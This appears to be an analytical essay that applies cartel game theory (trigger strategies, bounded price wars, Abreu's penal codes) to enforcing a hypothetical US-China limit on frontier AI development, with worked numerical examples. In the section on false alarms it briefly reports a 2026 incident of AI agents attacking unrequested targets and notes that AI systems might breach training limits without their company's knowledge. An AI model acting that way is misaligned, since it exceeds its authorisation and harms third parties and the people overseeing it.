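# Temporary punishment phases as a way to enforce limits on AI development

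## Why an AI pact would need a punishment, and the case for a temporary one

In the theory of repeated games, a punishment phase is a period in which players carry out a prearranged response to suspected cheating. Economists developed the idea largely with cartels in mind. Firms that collude to keep prices high cannot sue a member who undercuts them, so they cut prices too, and in some cartels the price war ends after a while and high prices return. A similar arrangement might hold together an agreement on artificial intelligence. For example, the United States and China might agree to restraint, meaning that they keep frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) at or below some limit. The alternative is racing, or development at full speed with no agreed limit. A bounded race would be a period of racing with a fixed end, after which both sides return to restraint. The threat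 of a bounded race might be enough to stop either side from cheating.

An AI pact between the US and China seems to need some threat of punishment, because no court or regulator can compel either government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that where no central authority exists, states rely first on their own strength, because help from others is uncertain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Good verification would let each side know that the other had cheated, but it would not make cheating unprofitable unless punishment followed.

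### Where things stood in late 2026

As of the third week of November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not announced an agreement to limit it.

The calls for limits came from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories say that each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, set out a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories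 had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of these companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together.

Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. According to the White House, they agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump meanwhile said that the US was not "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the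 dialogue should cover, including how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention a ceiling on training.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. Amodei (2026), the best-known advocate of a slower pace, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asks instead for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. A pact on limits is therefore still hypothetical, and it might well cap the rate of progress rather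 than forbid it, but restraint as defined above covers both.

### Why a promise is not enough

The difficulty is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose every quarter whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell below lists A's payoff for the quarter first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

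A quarter of mutual racing is worth 0 to each side, and a quarter of mutual restraint is worth 1. A side that races while its rival complies gets that 1 plus a one-time gain, *k*, also set to 1 here. The gain comes only once because the rival is assumed to find out by the end of the quarter and respond. The −1 for the side that complied while the other cheated is there to complete the table, and any negative number would work. These round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured what restraint or cheating would be worth to either government.

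A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (2 rather than 1) or races (0 rather than −1). The same holds for B, so both race and get 0, although each would get 1 if both showed restraint. A signed promise does not change the payoffs in the table.

This table may not fit frontier AI if both governments fear losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every state, including itself. A government that fully accepted this would see no gain in racing ahead of a compliant rival. With *k* below zero, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the two sides need reassurance about each other more than they need threats. But this holds only if both governments believe that small breaches are dangerous as well as large ones. A government might accept that an all-out sprint to superintelligence is suicidal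 and still think that secretly training somewhat past the limit is safe and useful. For that government *k* is positive, and its rival cannot easily tell which kind of government it faces.

### Ways to answer a cheat

Racing is only one possible answer. Hendrycks and colleagues favour sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disrupt the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think the AI powers are already in this position. Sabotage is attractive as a punishment because it takes away what the cheat was after without anyone having to build more dangerous systems. The drawback is the risk of escalation between nuclear powers, which the proposal tries to reduce through escalation ladders that both sides understand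 and data centres far from cities. The threat also fits a bid for dominance better than a modest overrun of a training limit, since few governments would bomb a data centre over a ten per cent excess.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Discussion of the plan refers to "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that implies computing hardware would be at risk if the deal failed. One commenter on the announcement understood the plan to mean that the treaty would eventually collapse and the arms race would resume. On that reading, the collapse would lead to an open-ended race even if nobody had threatened one.

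Sanctions, above all the denial of advanced chips, are less dangerous than sabotage, but they are already in use. Washington restricts chip exports to China with no AI pact in place, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while it seeks coordination. A penalty that a country already bears can deter it only at the margin. Washington could offer to lift the controls in return for compliance and threaten to restore them after a breach, but that would be a change of policy. China has leverage of its own in minerals such as gallium and germanium, whose export to the US it banned and then temporarily allowed again. Both governments currently use these tools in a trade dispute, so either could easily mistake a move made over tariffs for a response to cheating on AI, or the reverse.

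Either side can start racing at home, without access to the rival's territory or help from allies in enforcing an embargo. Racing is also what each side would do without a pact, which makes it the natural fallback. But it brings back, for everybody, the danger that the pact was meant to reduce.

### Racing for ever

Suppose that the two powers play the game in the table above every quarter, with no known last quarter. Cheating today can now reduce a player's later payoffs. How much that loss matters to the player depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one quarter later. δ reflects both the player's patience and the chance that the game will continue. If a government saw a 10% chance each quarter that the game would end, because one side had gained a lead the other couldn't close or a new leader had abandoned the treaty, its δ could not exceed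 0.9 however patient it was.

The simplest threat is the grim trigger, a strategy that answers any breach by ending cooperation for ever. Both sides restrain themselves until somebody races, and from then on both race. A side that always complies receives 1 each quarter, which adds up to

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats receives 1 + *k* at once and then 0 forever. Cheating is therefore no better than complying as long as 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + *k*, which means δ must be at least *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1 the threshold is one half. This is very low, since a government that valued next quarter half as much as this one would be extremely short-sighted. Even if cheating gained nine quarters' worth of restraint, a δ of 0.9 would be enough. In theory, then, the threat of a permanent race would deter almost any government.

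A trigger, the observed event that starts a punishment, can be a false alarm, firing when neither government has cheated. Inspectors might misread a data centre's power use. A company might also break the limit without its government's knowledge, or its AI systems might do so without the company's. That last possibility is more plausible than it was. One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Suppose the probability of a false alarm is 5% each quarter. Under a grim trigger, the pact then lasts five years on average and has about a 13% chance of surviving ten, even if neither government ever cheats. With δ = 0.95, restraint without false alarms would be worth 20 to each side. False alarms reduce that to about 10.3 under a grim trigger, or to 17 if each one leads to a year of racing and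 then a return to restraint.

The other problem is whether anyone would believe the threat. The grim trigger is credible in the narrow sense that the punisher would find it worthwhile to carry out, because if A expects B to race, A's best reply is to race as well. But after a breach, the two governments face a future worth 0 to each of them, and restarting the pact would give each a future worth 20. One of them will propose restarting it. Game theorists call an agreement to skip or shorten the punishment renegotiation, and a cheat who foresees it has little to fear. If the two sides resumed the pact after a single quarter of racing, the cheat would have gained 1 and lost 0.95, and so come out ahead. Where racing risks a catastrophe for the punisher too, the wish to call off the punishment can only be stronger, and the rival will know it.

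### What a fixed end might change

A bounded race writes the return into the agreement. Restraint resumes on a set date, and nobody needs to negotiate a new treaty in the middle of a crisis. If the race lasts *T* quarters and breaches come to light at once, it deters cheating when the payoffs lost during the race at least match the gain:

δ + δ² + … + δ^*T* ≥ *k*.

With *k* = 1, one quarter of racing is not enough to deter a player who discounts the future at all. Two quarters are enough for any δ above about 0.62. At δ = 0.95, the cheat loses about 1.85 over two quarters, nearly twice what it gained. A more tempting breach requires a longer punishment, at least six quarters with *k* = 5 and the same δ. These results depend on the assumed payoffs and do not account for false alarms, slow detection, or the chips, trained models and know-how that a burst of training would leave behind.

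Both sides would also be less tempted to skip a temporary punishment than a permanent one, though some temptation would remain. Each would gain about 3.7 by calling off a four-quarter race on its first day, compared with 20 for calling off a permanent race.

Both sides can also make a race harsher instead of longer by spending recklessly enough to push their payoffs below 0. A harsh quarter deters more than a mild one, but it also gives both governments more reason to call the race off. So the question is how severe and how long a bounded race must be to make cheating a losing move, and whether any race that meets this test is also credible, meaning that the injured side would carry it out and the other side would expect it to. For cartels, Green and Porter showed how price wars of limited length can sustain cooperation when firms see only a noisy signal of one another's conduct, and Abreu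 showed how the promise of renewed cooperation can make a short, harsh punishment credible. Two 2026 models of an AI pause, by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, rely on a permanent race or a single response, so cartel theory is the place to begin for a race with a fixed end.

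## How a noisy signal sets off a price war of fixed length

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. The firms sell an identical product, and each decides every period how much to make. The price depends on their total output and on a random shock to demand that none of them can observe. A low price could therefore result from a member secretly overproducing or from weak demand.

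The firms agree beforehand on a quota for each member, a trigger price and the length of a price war. While the price stays at or above the trigger, every firm keeps to its quota. Once the price falls below it, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the amount that maximises its own profit given what the others produce. This is how the firms would behave with no cartel. The war lasts the agreed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then the firms return to their quotas until the price next falls below the trigger.

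A firm that produces a little more than its quota earns more today. It also pushes the price down slightly, which makes a war slightly more likely, and a war would cost it the difference between cartel profits and Cournot profits for as long as the fighting lasted. The agreement holds if, at the quota, the extra profit and the extra risk exactly balance for every firm. In Green and Porter's notation, lightly simplified, a firm that keeps to its quota can expect profits worth

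*V* = *d*/(1 − β) + (γ − *d*)/[1 − β + (β − β^*T*)*F*].

β is the discount factor, γ the profit per period under the cartel, *d* the profit per period under Cournot competition, and *F* the probability that the price falls below the trigger even though every firm has complied. A war lasts *T* − 1 periods. The firm gets what it would earn with no cartel, plus a gain from colluding that shrinks as wars become longer or more frequent.

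They illustrate this with a trade association that publishes prices every week. If there is a 2.5% chance of a low price in any normal week and a war lasts ten weeks, the industry alternates between about forty weeks of high prices and ten weeks of war. These numbers are close to the estimates they cite for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

The model fits only industries where conditions are stable over time and firms can vary nothing but their output, so they cannot single out a suspect and punish it alone. The firms must also all see the same signal, and it must be an imperfect guide to what they did. An AI pact would probably meet the imperfect-signal condition easily but the stability condition poorly, because the technology would keep changing while the pact was in force.

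### Why the firms fight when nobody has cheated

If the agreement works, complying is each firm's most profitable choice, so every firm complies. Green and Porter say that "no firm ever defects from the cartel". The firms can all work this out, so a firm that sees a low price concludes that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, so every price war in the model follows weak demand, and the firms know that no one cheated.

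The firms have to respond to a low price even when none of them caused it by overproducing. If each expected the others to ignore low prices, overproduction would carry no penalty and each would overproduce. The threat of a price war deters them only if they do start one whenever the price is low. Once a war starts, a single firm can't do better by keeping to its quota, because Cournot output is the best reply to Cournot output. The firms would all gain by calling the war off together, which is the problem of renegotiation again, but the model assumes that they don't.

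Economists had usually taken a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel had broken down or was fighting off a new entrant. Green and Porter argue that repeated price wars may be part of how a healthy cartel works. By the same reasoning, an AI race of limited length between the United States and China would not show that their pact had failed.

The punishment would still be hard to explain to the public, because two governments would have to resume a dangerous race when each believed the other had probably kept its word. Adding some real cheating to the model does not change this much. Suppose there is a 2% chance each quarter that one side cheats for a reason outside the model, such as a reckless new leader, and that an alarm sounds 60% of the time when somebody cheats and 10% of the time when nobody does. After an alarm, the chance that somebody cheated is only about 11%.

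### A bounded race with a fallible alarm

Textbooks often replace the price with a signal that takes only two values. In Nilssen's *Strategic Competition*, for example, each firm watches its own sales and starts a finite punishment when they are low. The same simplification turns the previous section's quarterly game into a model of a bounded race. Applying this model to AI extrapolates from the cartel literature, and the numbers below are invented for illustration.

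At the end of each quarter of restraint, both governments observe whether an alarm sounds. It sounds with probability *p* if both complied and with a higher probability *q* if one cheated. After an alarm, both sides race for *T* quarters and then return to restraint. As before, each side gets 1 for a quarter of mutual restraint and 0 for a quarter of racing, and a side that cheats gets 1 + *k* for that quarter.

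Let *V* be the value of the pact to one side at the start of a quarter of restraint. That side receives 1 now. If no alarm sounds, restraint continues next quarter. If one does, restraint comes back *T* quarters later than it otherwise would have. So

*V* = 1 + δ(1 − *p*)*V* + δ*p*·δ^*T*·*V*,

which can be rearranged to

*V* = 1 / [(1 − δ) + δ*p*(1 − δ^*T*)].

A race therefore costs each side *L* = (1 − δ^*T*)*V*, the loss from having the pact restart *T* quarters late. A side that cheats for one quarter gains *k* and raises the probability of that loss from *p* to *q*. Since the race begins a quarter later, cheating does not pay if *k* ≤ δ(*q* − *p*)*L*. Putting in the expressions for *L* and *V* gives the condition on the length of the race:

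*k* ≤ δ(*q* − *p*)(1 − δ^*T*) / [(1 − δ) + δ*p*(1 − δ^*T*)].

Checking a single quarter of cheating is enough. In a game of this kind, if no one-quarter departure from the agreed strategy is profitable, longer departures aren't either. With a perfect alarm (*p* = 0 and *q* = 1), the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δ^*T* ≥ *k*, as in the previous section.

Take δ = 0.95, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6. For a race of two quarters the right-hand side is 0.78, which is less than *k*. For three quarters it is 1.07, so the race must last at least that long. With a three-quarter race, the pact is worth about 15.7 to each side, and a race lowers that value by about 2.24. Cheating raises the chance of a race by 50 percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.5 × 2.24, or about 1.07, which exceeds the gain of 1.

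Nobody cheats, so every alarm is false. On average, the two powers show restraint for ten quarters before an alarm, race for three, and start again, so they race about 23% of the time. The average value per quarter, (1 − δ)*V*, is 0.79, compared with 1 for restraint that never breaks down. A permanent race after the first alarm would also deter cheating, by a wide margin, but the average value would be only 0.34.

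The results depend heavily on how reliably the alarm detects cheating. The table keeps δ, *k* and *p* at their earlier values and changes only the chance of detecting cheating.

| Chance of an alarm if one side cheats (*q*) | Shortest race that deters | Share of time spent racing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 quarters | 17% | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 3 quarters | 23% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 6 quarters | 38% | 0.67 |
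| 0.3 | 15 quarters | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | none | – | – |

With *q* = 0.3, the two sides would race most of the time under a pact meant to prevent a race. With *q* = 0.2, no race is long enough to deter cheating, so there can be no pact. A longer race makes every alarm more harmful, including false ones. This lowers the value of the pact that cheating puts at risk, so beyond some length, extending the race stops helping. However patient the two sides are, the threat of a race can deter cheating only if *q* is greater than (1 + *k*)*p*. With *k* = 1, an alarm has to be more than twice as likely after cheating as after compliance.

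### What false alarms cost

It would be natural to look for a better combination of length and harshness that deters cheating at a lower cost. In this model there isn't one. The value equation can be written as (1 − δ)*V* = 1 − δ*pL*, so the average value falls short of 1 by the expected cost of false alarms. When deterrence only just holds, *L* equals *k*/[δ(*q* − *p*)]. Substituting that in gives

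average value = 1 − *kp*/(*q* − *p*).

Neither the length of the race nor its harshness appears in the formula, and nor does δ. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6 the average is 0.8. (The example above gives 0.79 because a race of three whole quarters is slightly longer than necessary. The exact length would be 2.75.)

If the two sides replaced the 2.75 quarters of ordinary racing with one very harsh quarter, worth about −1.3 to each of them, each would lose the same 2.1 in total. The harsh quarter would deter cheating equally well and leave the same average of 0.8. Abreu's work on harsh punishments addresses whether either side would go through with it. A lottery would work equally well, because racing forever after 14% of alarms and ignoring the rest has the same expected loss as racing for three quarters after every alarm. The size of the expected loss deters cheating, and false alarms impose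 that loss on the innocent in the same proportion however the two sides arrange it.

Improving the pact therefore requires a better alarm. The formula can also be written as 1 − *k*/(*q*/*p* − 1), so the average depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p* and on the temptation *k*. An alarm that caught 12% of cheats and went off falsely 2% of the time would support the same average of 0.8 as one with 60% and 10%, but the race would have to last 21 quarters instead of three. Reducing false alarms is particularly valuable. Starting from 60% and 10%, halving the false alarms raises the average to 0.91, while catching every cheat raises it only to 0.89.

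The size of the temptation matters just as much. In the previous section, with a perfect alarm, a six-quarter race was enough to deter a breach worth *k* = 5. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, no race is long enough to deter it, even if both sides are almost perfectly patient.

All this waste arises because a race hurts both sides. If the alarm pointed to one government, that government could pay the other a fine, and a false alarm would transfer value between them without destroying any. Green and Porter rule this out by assuming that firms can't identify a suspect. Inspections of a particular country's data centres would often identify one, so an AI pact could use fines, perhaps paid in chips or relaxed export controls. But a government that believes it was falsely accused may refuse to pay, and the other side would then need a further threat to make it pay. A bounded race might be more useful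 as the punishment for refusing a fine than as the response to every alarm.

### Choosing the threshold and the length together

So far *p* and *q* have been fixed, but the members of a real cartel choose the trigger price. With a lower trigger price, the cartel has fewer false alarms but also catches fewer cheats. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter 1981, published in a journal in 1983) works out which trigger price and length of war are best for the cartel. According to an extract from a 1992 survey by Pearce, posted as *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), Porter often found that a permanent war was best.

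A permanent race was far worse than a short one in the example above, but it can be better if the alarm's threshold is high enough. Suppose the signal is an estimate of how much computing power a country has used for training, with δ = 0.95 and *k* = 1 as before. Honest estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, and cheating shifts the curve up by two standard deviations. If the alarm sounds at 1.3 standard deviations above the honest average, it goes off falsely about 10% of the time and catches 76% of cheats. A race of two quarters then deters cheating, and the average value is 0.85. If the threshold is 3.6 standard deviations, the alarm catches only about one cheat in eighteen, but an honest estimate crosses it about once in 6,300 quarters. Only an extremely long race then deters cheating, but the two sides will almost certainly never have to hold it. With a permanent race, the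 average value is 0.997.

Far out in the tail of a bell curve, a reading is much more likely to come from a cheat than from a complier. Raising the threshold therefore keeps increasing the ratio of *q* to *p*, which brings the waste down towards zero. But the punishment also has to grow, and it can't exceed the total value of the pact.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best symmetric arrangement a cartel could use, without assuming a trigger price or a price war of fixed length. They found that the cartel never needs more than two output levels and two sets of prices. After a period of cooperation, the firms either continue with the best equilibrium available or switch to the worst one. According to Pearce's survey, this is because punishing a wider set of prices more mildly distinguishes good behaviour from bad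 less well. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) extended this pattern, which they call "bang-bang", to a broad class of games in which the players differ from one another.

Two features of this arrangement are awkward for a bounded race. The response isn't graded, so an estimate slightly over the threshold brings the full punishment and one slightly under it brings none. The punishment also has no fixed end, because once the firms start fighting, the next price determines whether they fight for another period or go back to cooperating. A cartel that sets a fixed end date therefore gives up some efficiency for clarity. I expect the clarity to be worth more than the efficiency to two governments that will argue about most other things.

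The argument for a permanent race also depends on the noise following a bell curve. Nobody knows how often a reading would fall 3.6 standard deviations out when everyone complies, and some false alarms, such as those caused by an inspector's blunder or a rogue company, have nothing to do with the reading. Suppose such events set off the alarm in 2% of quarters, whatever the threshold. A permanent race then gives an average value of at most about 0.72. The best choice is a threshold just under 2.2 standard deviations and a race of three quarters, which give an average of about 0.915. A short race is better than a permanent one when some false alarms are unavoidable, as they surely would be in an AI pact.

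Porter also found that a cartel should restrain its output less than a monopolist would. Near the most profitable total output, producing slightly more costs the cartel almost nothing but makes cheating less tempting, so the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars. The best total output rises or stays the same as demand becomes noisier and as the number of firms grows. With very many firms it reaches the Cournot level, where the cartel gains nothing over ordinary competition. An AI pact built on the same logic would set its ceiling somewhat higher than the two governments would choose if they trusted each other, and higher still if verification were poor.

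### Collecting evidence before acting

The two sides could also wait and judge several quarters of evidence together. Suppose inspectors publish their readings every two quarters, and a race follows only if both readings are bad. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6 for each reading, two complying governments face a 1% chance of a race at each review. If one of them cheats in one of the two quarters, the chance is 6%. Cheating still makes a race six times as likely, but there are half as many occasions for a false alarm, and the average value rises from 0.8 to about 0.9.

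The drawback of this scheme is that the race must last much longer. At δ = 0.95, even a permanent race would not deter cheating. At δ = 0.98, a race of 31 quarters, nearly eight years, is enough, and false alarms would start a race about once in fifty years.

The scheme also works only if the inspectors keep the first reading to themselves. A government that knew the first reading was clean could cheat in the second quarter with no risk, since one bad reading cannot start a race. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, treat the reporting lag as a separate variable. A shorter lag, a lower interest rate and more frequent decisions all have the same effect when players observe one another perfectly, but their effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. The parties to an AI pact would have a strong reason to want early warning of a breach, however,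 so holding back readings could be dangerous in a way that it is not for a cartel.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies statistical testing to agreements in which players choose their actions at random with agreed odds. Each player sees what the others did but not the odds they used, like someone trying to tell from a series of tosses whether a coin is fair. The players keep testing whether the record fits the agreement and switch to punishment when the evidence against it is strong enough.

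One version of their test caps the probability of ever punishing an innocent player. This is a much stronger guarantee than a cap on the false-alarm rate in each quarter, since a 10% quarterly rate gives about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. If the lifetime probability were 5%, even punishment by a permanent race would lower the pact's expected value to two complying governments by at most 5%.

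That seems to avoid Green and Porter's costly price wars, but only if the players are very patient and the definition of equilibrium lets them disregard very unlikely histories. The test also protects only against a player who cheats in the same way in every period, so the guarantee would not cover a government that complied for years and then cheated. Capitaine and colleagues offer a second version that examines the record in separate blocks and deters any pattern of cheating, but it loses the lifetime cap on false punishments. Both versions punish forever, so they help with designing the trigger but not with deciding how long a race should last.

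There is also a limit on what any scheme can achieve. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, presents a bound that he and Sugaya derived, and which holds for every equilibrium of every repeated game:

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the odds of each signal. For a yes-or-no alarm it is (*q* − *p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. With *p* = 0.1, that is about 2.8 when *q* = 0.6 and about 0.44 when *q* = 0.3. Deterring the same gain from cheating with the weaker alarm would require δ/(1 − δ) to be about six times as large, which means raising δ from 0.95 to about 0.99. The variance term refers to players' payoffs while everybody complies. If it were zero, the players could not deter any gain from cheating. So with a noisy signal, payoffs have to vary even when nobody cheats, whether through wars that hurt everyone,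 as in Green and Porter, or through transfers from one side to the other.

### When the two sides see different alarms

Everything above assumes that both governments see the same alarm. Wolitzky uses a two-period game to show that cooperation can fail when they don't. The players first face a prisoner's dilemma, then each chooses a good or a bad way of continuing and wants to match the other's choice. If each player receives a private signal of what the other did, and the errors in the two signals are independent, then the players do not cooperate in the first period in any equilibrium where each strictly prefers its own strategy, even if the signals are almost perfectly accurate.

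Suppose A expects B to comply and then gets a bad signal. A attributes the signal to error, and B's own signal gives B no hint that A has seen anything wrong. So A expects B to continue as normal and does the same. But this means A would not punish B for cheating, so B cheats.

Cooperation can survive if the two signals are highly correlated, or if the players announce what they have seen. Governments that rely on intelligence agencies to watch each other in secret come close to meeting neither condition, because each would have to decide alone whether its evidence was an error and whether the other side was about to start racing. A joint inspection body that gave both governments the same reading at the same time would avoid this problem, even if its readings were less accurate than the agencies' own.

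## How a short, harsh punishment can be made credible

Suppose an alarm that both governments can see has just sounded. If the agreement calls for an ordinary race, neither side needs persuading, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But if it calls for one very harsh quarter, worth −1.3 to each side, either government would do better that quarter by leaving the other to carry out the punishment alone. If each expects the other to back out, the threat deters nobody. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how the promise of renewed cooperation can persuade both sides to carry out such a punishment.

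### Punishing a refusal to punish

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) describes a strategy as a set of paths. The players follow one path while everybody keeps to the agreement. The others are punishments, planned sequences of moves that begin when somebody departs from the current path, whether by cheating or by failing to carry out a punishment. A penal code is a full set of these punishments.

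A punishment plan could need one response to each offence, another to each refusal to punish that offence, and so on without end. Abreu proved that *n* players can do just as well with only *n* + 1 paths, so two governments, A and B, need three: restraint, a punishment for A and a punishment for B. Whatever A does wrong, the players start A's punishment. If A then refuses to comply with it, they start it again from the beginning.

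When players discount the future, each has an equilibrium that is worst for them, and no credible threat against that player can be harsher. If nobody is ever punished by mistake, there is no reason to reserve this threat for serious offences, so a slight overrun of a training limit could bring the same response as a sprint for superintelligence. False alarms undermine this argument because innocent players would sometimes receive the full punishment.

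Simple codes can also fail when players move in turn within a period, as *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) discusses. Two governments that watch each other throughout the quarter may be closer to that case than to Abreu's, in which all players choose at once.

### One bad period, then cooperation

Abreu's *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986) applies the idea to cartels whose firms choose how much to produce and, unlike Green and Porter's firms, can see what the others did. The best punishment that treats every firm alike lasts one period. All the firms overproduce so heavily that they earn less than they would under ordinary competition, and then go back to cooperating. Economists call the bad period the stick and the return to cooperation the carrot. According to passages from Abreu's paper quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005),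 this punishment is more severe than going back to Cournot output forever and can be calculated from two simultaneous equations. The carrot is the most profitable level of collusion that the stick can support.

The formulas in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter of lecture notes, give a small example. Two firms sell the same good at a price equal to 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs 0.1 to make, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. If each firm keeps to a quota of 0.225, it earns about 0.101 per period. A firm that cheats earns about 0.114 for one period. Permanent Cournot competition would leave each firm with 0.09 per period, which is slightly too mild a punishment to deter cheating unless δ is at least 0.53.

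Now suppose that after any breach, each firm makes 1.0125 units, four and a half times its quota, for one period. The price falls to zero and each firm loses 0.101. The firms return to their quotas in the next period. The loss and the later cartel profits have a combined present value of zero, so a firm that cheats gets 0.114 in total, while a firm that complies gets 0.2025.

In the bad period, either firm could avoid its whole loss by producing nothing, because its rival's output is already enough to push the price to zero. But the stick would then start again in the next period, delaying the return to cartel profits by a period. In this example the two choices are worth exactly the same, so the stick is as harsh as it can be without either firm refusing to take part.

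If the punishment is a return to Cournot competition, the firms need no later reward for carrying it out, because neither could gain by deviating, whether the punishment lasts one period or forever. If the punishment pushes profits below the Cournot level, at least one firm could always gain in the short term by deviating, and only the effect on its later payoffs can deter it.

The lecture notes also cover price wars that last several periods and restart if any firm deviates. The temptation to deviate is strongest in the first period, when the return to high prices is furthest away, so firms that comply in the first period will comply in the rest. If the firms choose the severity well, a longer war can sustain as much collusion as a one-period war, but no more.

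### The harsh quarter in the AI example

None of this work on cartels concerns AI, and the payoffs below are the invented ones from the earlier sections. Let *s* be what each side gets in the harsh quarter. Let *d* be the most that one side could get by sitting it out, that is, by doing whatever pays it best that quarter while the other side carries out the punishment. Both sides return to restraint afterwards, unless somebody sat out, in which case they repeat the harsh quarter. With a perfect alarm, the arrangement holds if it meets two conditions:

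- *k* ≤ δ(1 − *s*), so that the stick outweighs the gain from cheating;
- *d* − *s* ≤ δ(1 − *s*), so that the carrot outweighs the gain from sitting out the stick.

The right-hand sides match because, whether a side cheats or doesn't take part in the stick, it spends the next quarter under the stick instead of in restraint, and so loses 1 − *s* one quarter later.

With δ = 0.95 and *k* = 1, the harsh quarter must be worth about −0.053 or less, so an ordinary quarter of racing, worth 0, is not quite harsh enough. At −0.053, a side would still prefer to carry out the punishment even if it could earn almost 0.95 that quarter by refusing.

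If the alarm is fallible, the punishment must be much harsher. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, the harsh quarter must be worth about −1.3, as in the previous section. The pact is then worth 16 to each side at the start of a quarter of restraint and 13.9 at the start of the harsh quarter. A side that sits out the harsh quarter gets *d* for that quarter and faces the same punishment in the next, when the pact is still worth 13.9. Carrying out the punishment is at least as good as sitting out if *d* is no more than 5% of 13.9, or about 0.69. If a government could get about 0 by racing in the ordinary way, *d* would be well below that limit.

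On average, the two sides now race in one quarter out of eleven, or 9% of the time, compared with 23% when a race lasted three quarters, but false alarms harm them about as much as before.

The next table uses the same *p*, *q*, δ and *k* and lists punishments of different lengths, each just severe enough to deter cheating. All give an average value of 0.80. The last column shows the most a side could gain by sitting out the first quarter and still prefer to take part.

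| Length of punishment | Payoff per quarter of punishment | Share of time spent on punishment | Gain from sitting out that the carrot covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −1.31 | 9% | 2.00 |
| 2 quarters | −0.28 | 17% | 0.97 |
| 3 quarters | 0.06 | 23% | 0.63 |
| 6 quarters | 0.40 | 38% | 0.29 |
| 12 quarters | 0.57 | 55% | 0.12 |
| Forever | 0.69 | all of it, after the first alarm | 0 |

A short punishment can overcome a stronger temptation to stop carrying it out, because the reward for completing it, a return to cooperation, comes sooner. A permanent punishment offers no such reward, so it works only if each side is already doing its best against the other. But a short punishment must be harsh enough to deter violations, which requires a way to make a quarter that bad.

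These figures also assume that each side can see whether the other carried out the punishment. That may be hard, since a government could announce an all-out effort and quietly do much less. If inspectors could detect this only as well as they detect cheating, with the same alarm rates of 60% and 10%, and every alarm repeated the harsh quarter, that quarter would have to be worth about −1.1 or less to deter cheating. But it would have to be worth at least about −0.9 to keep a side from slipping back to ordinary racing, which is worth 0. No single quarter meets both requirements. An ordinary race lasting three quarters would still work, because neither side gains by leaving it.

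Even with the promise of renewed cooperation afterward, the governments would still want to agree to skip the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989) raised this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* for threats that also hurt the punisher. Each government would gain 2.1 by cancelling the harsh quarter, nearly as much as the 2.24 it would gain by cancelling three quarters of ordinary punishment.

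### Is an AI race a stick?

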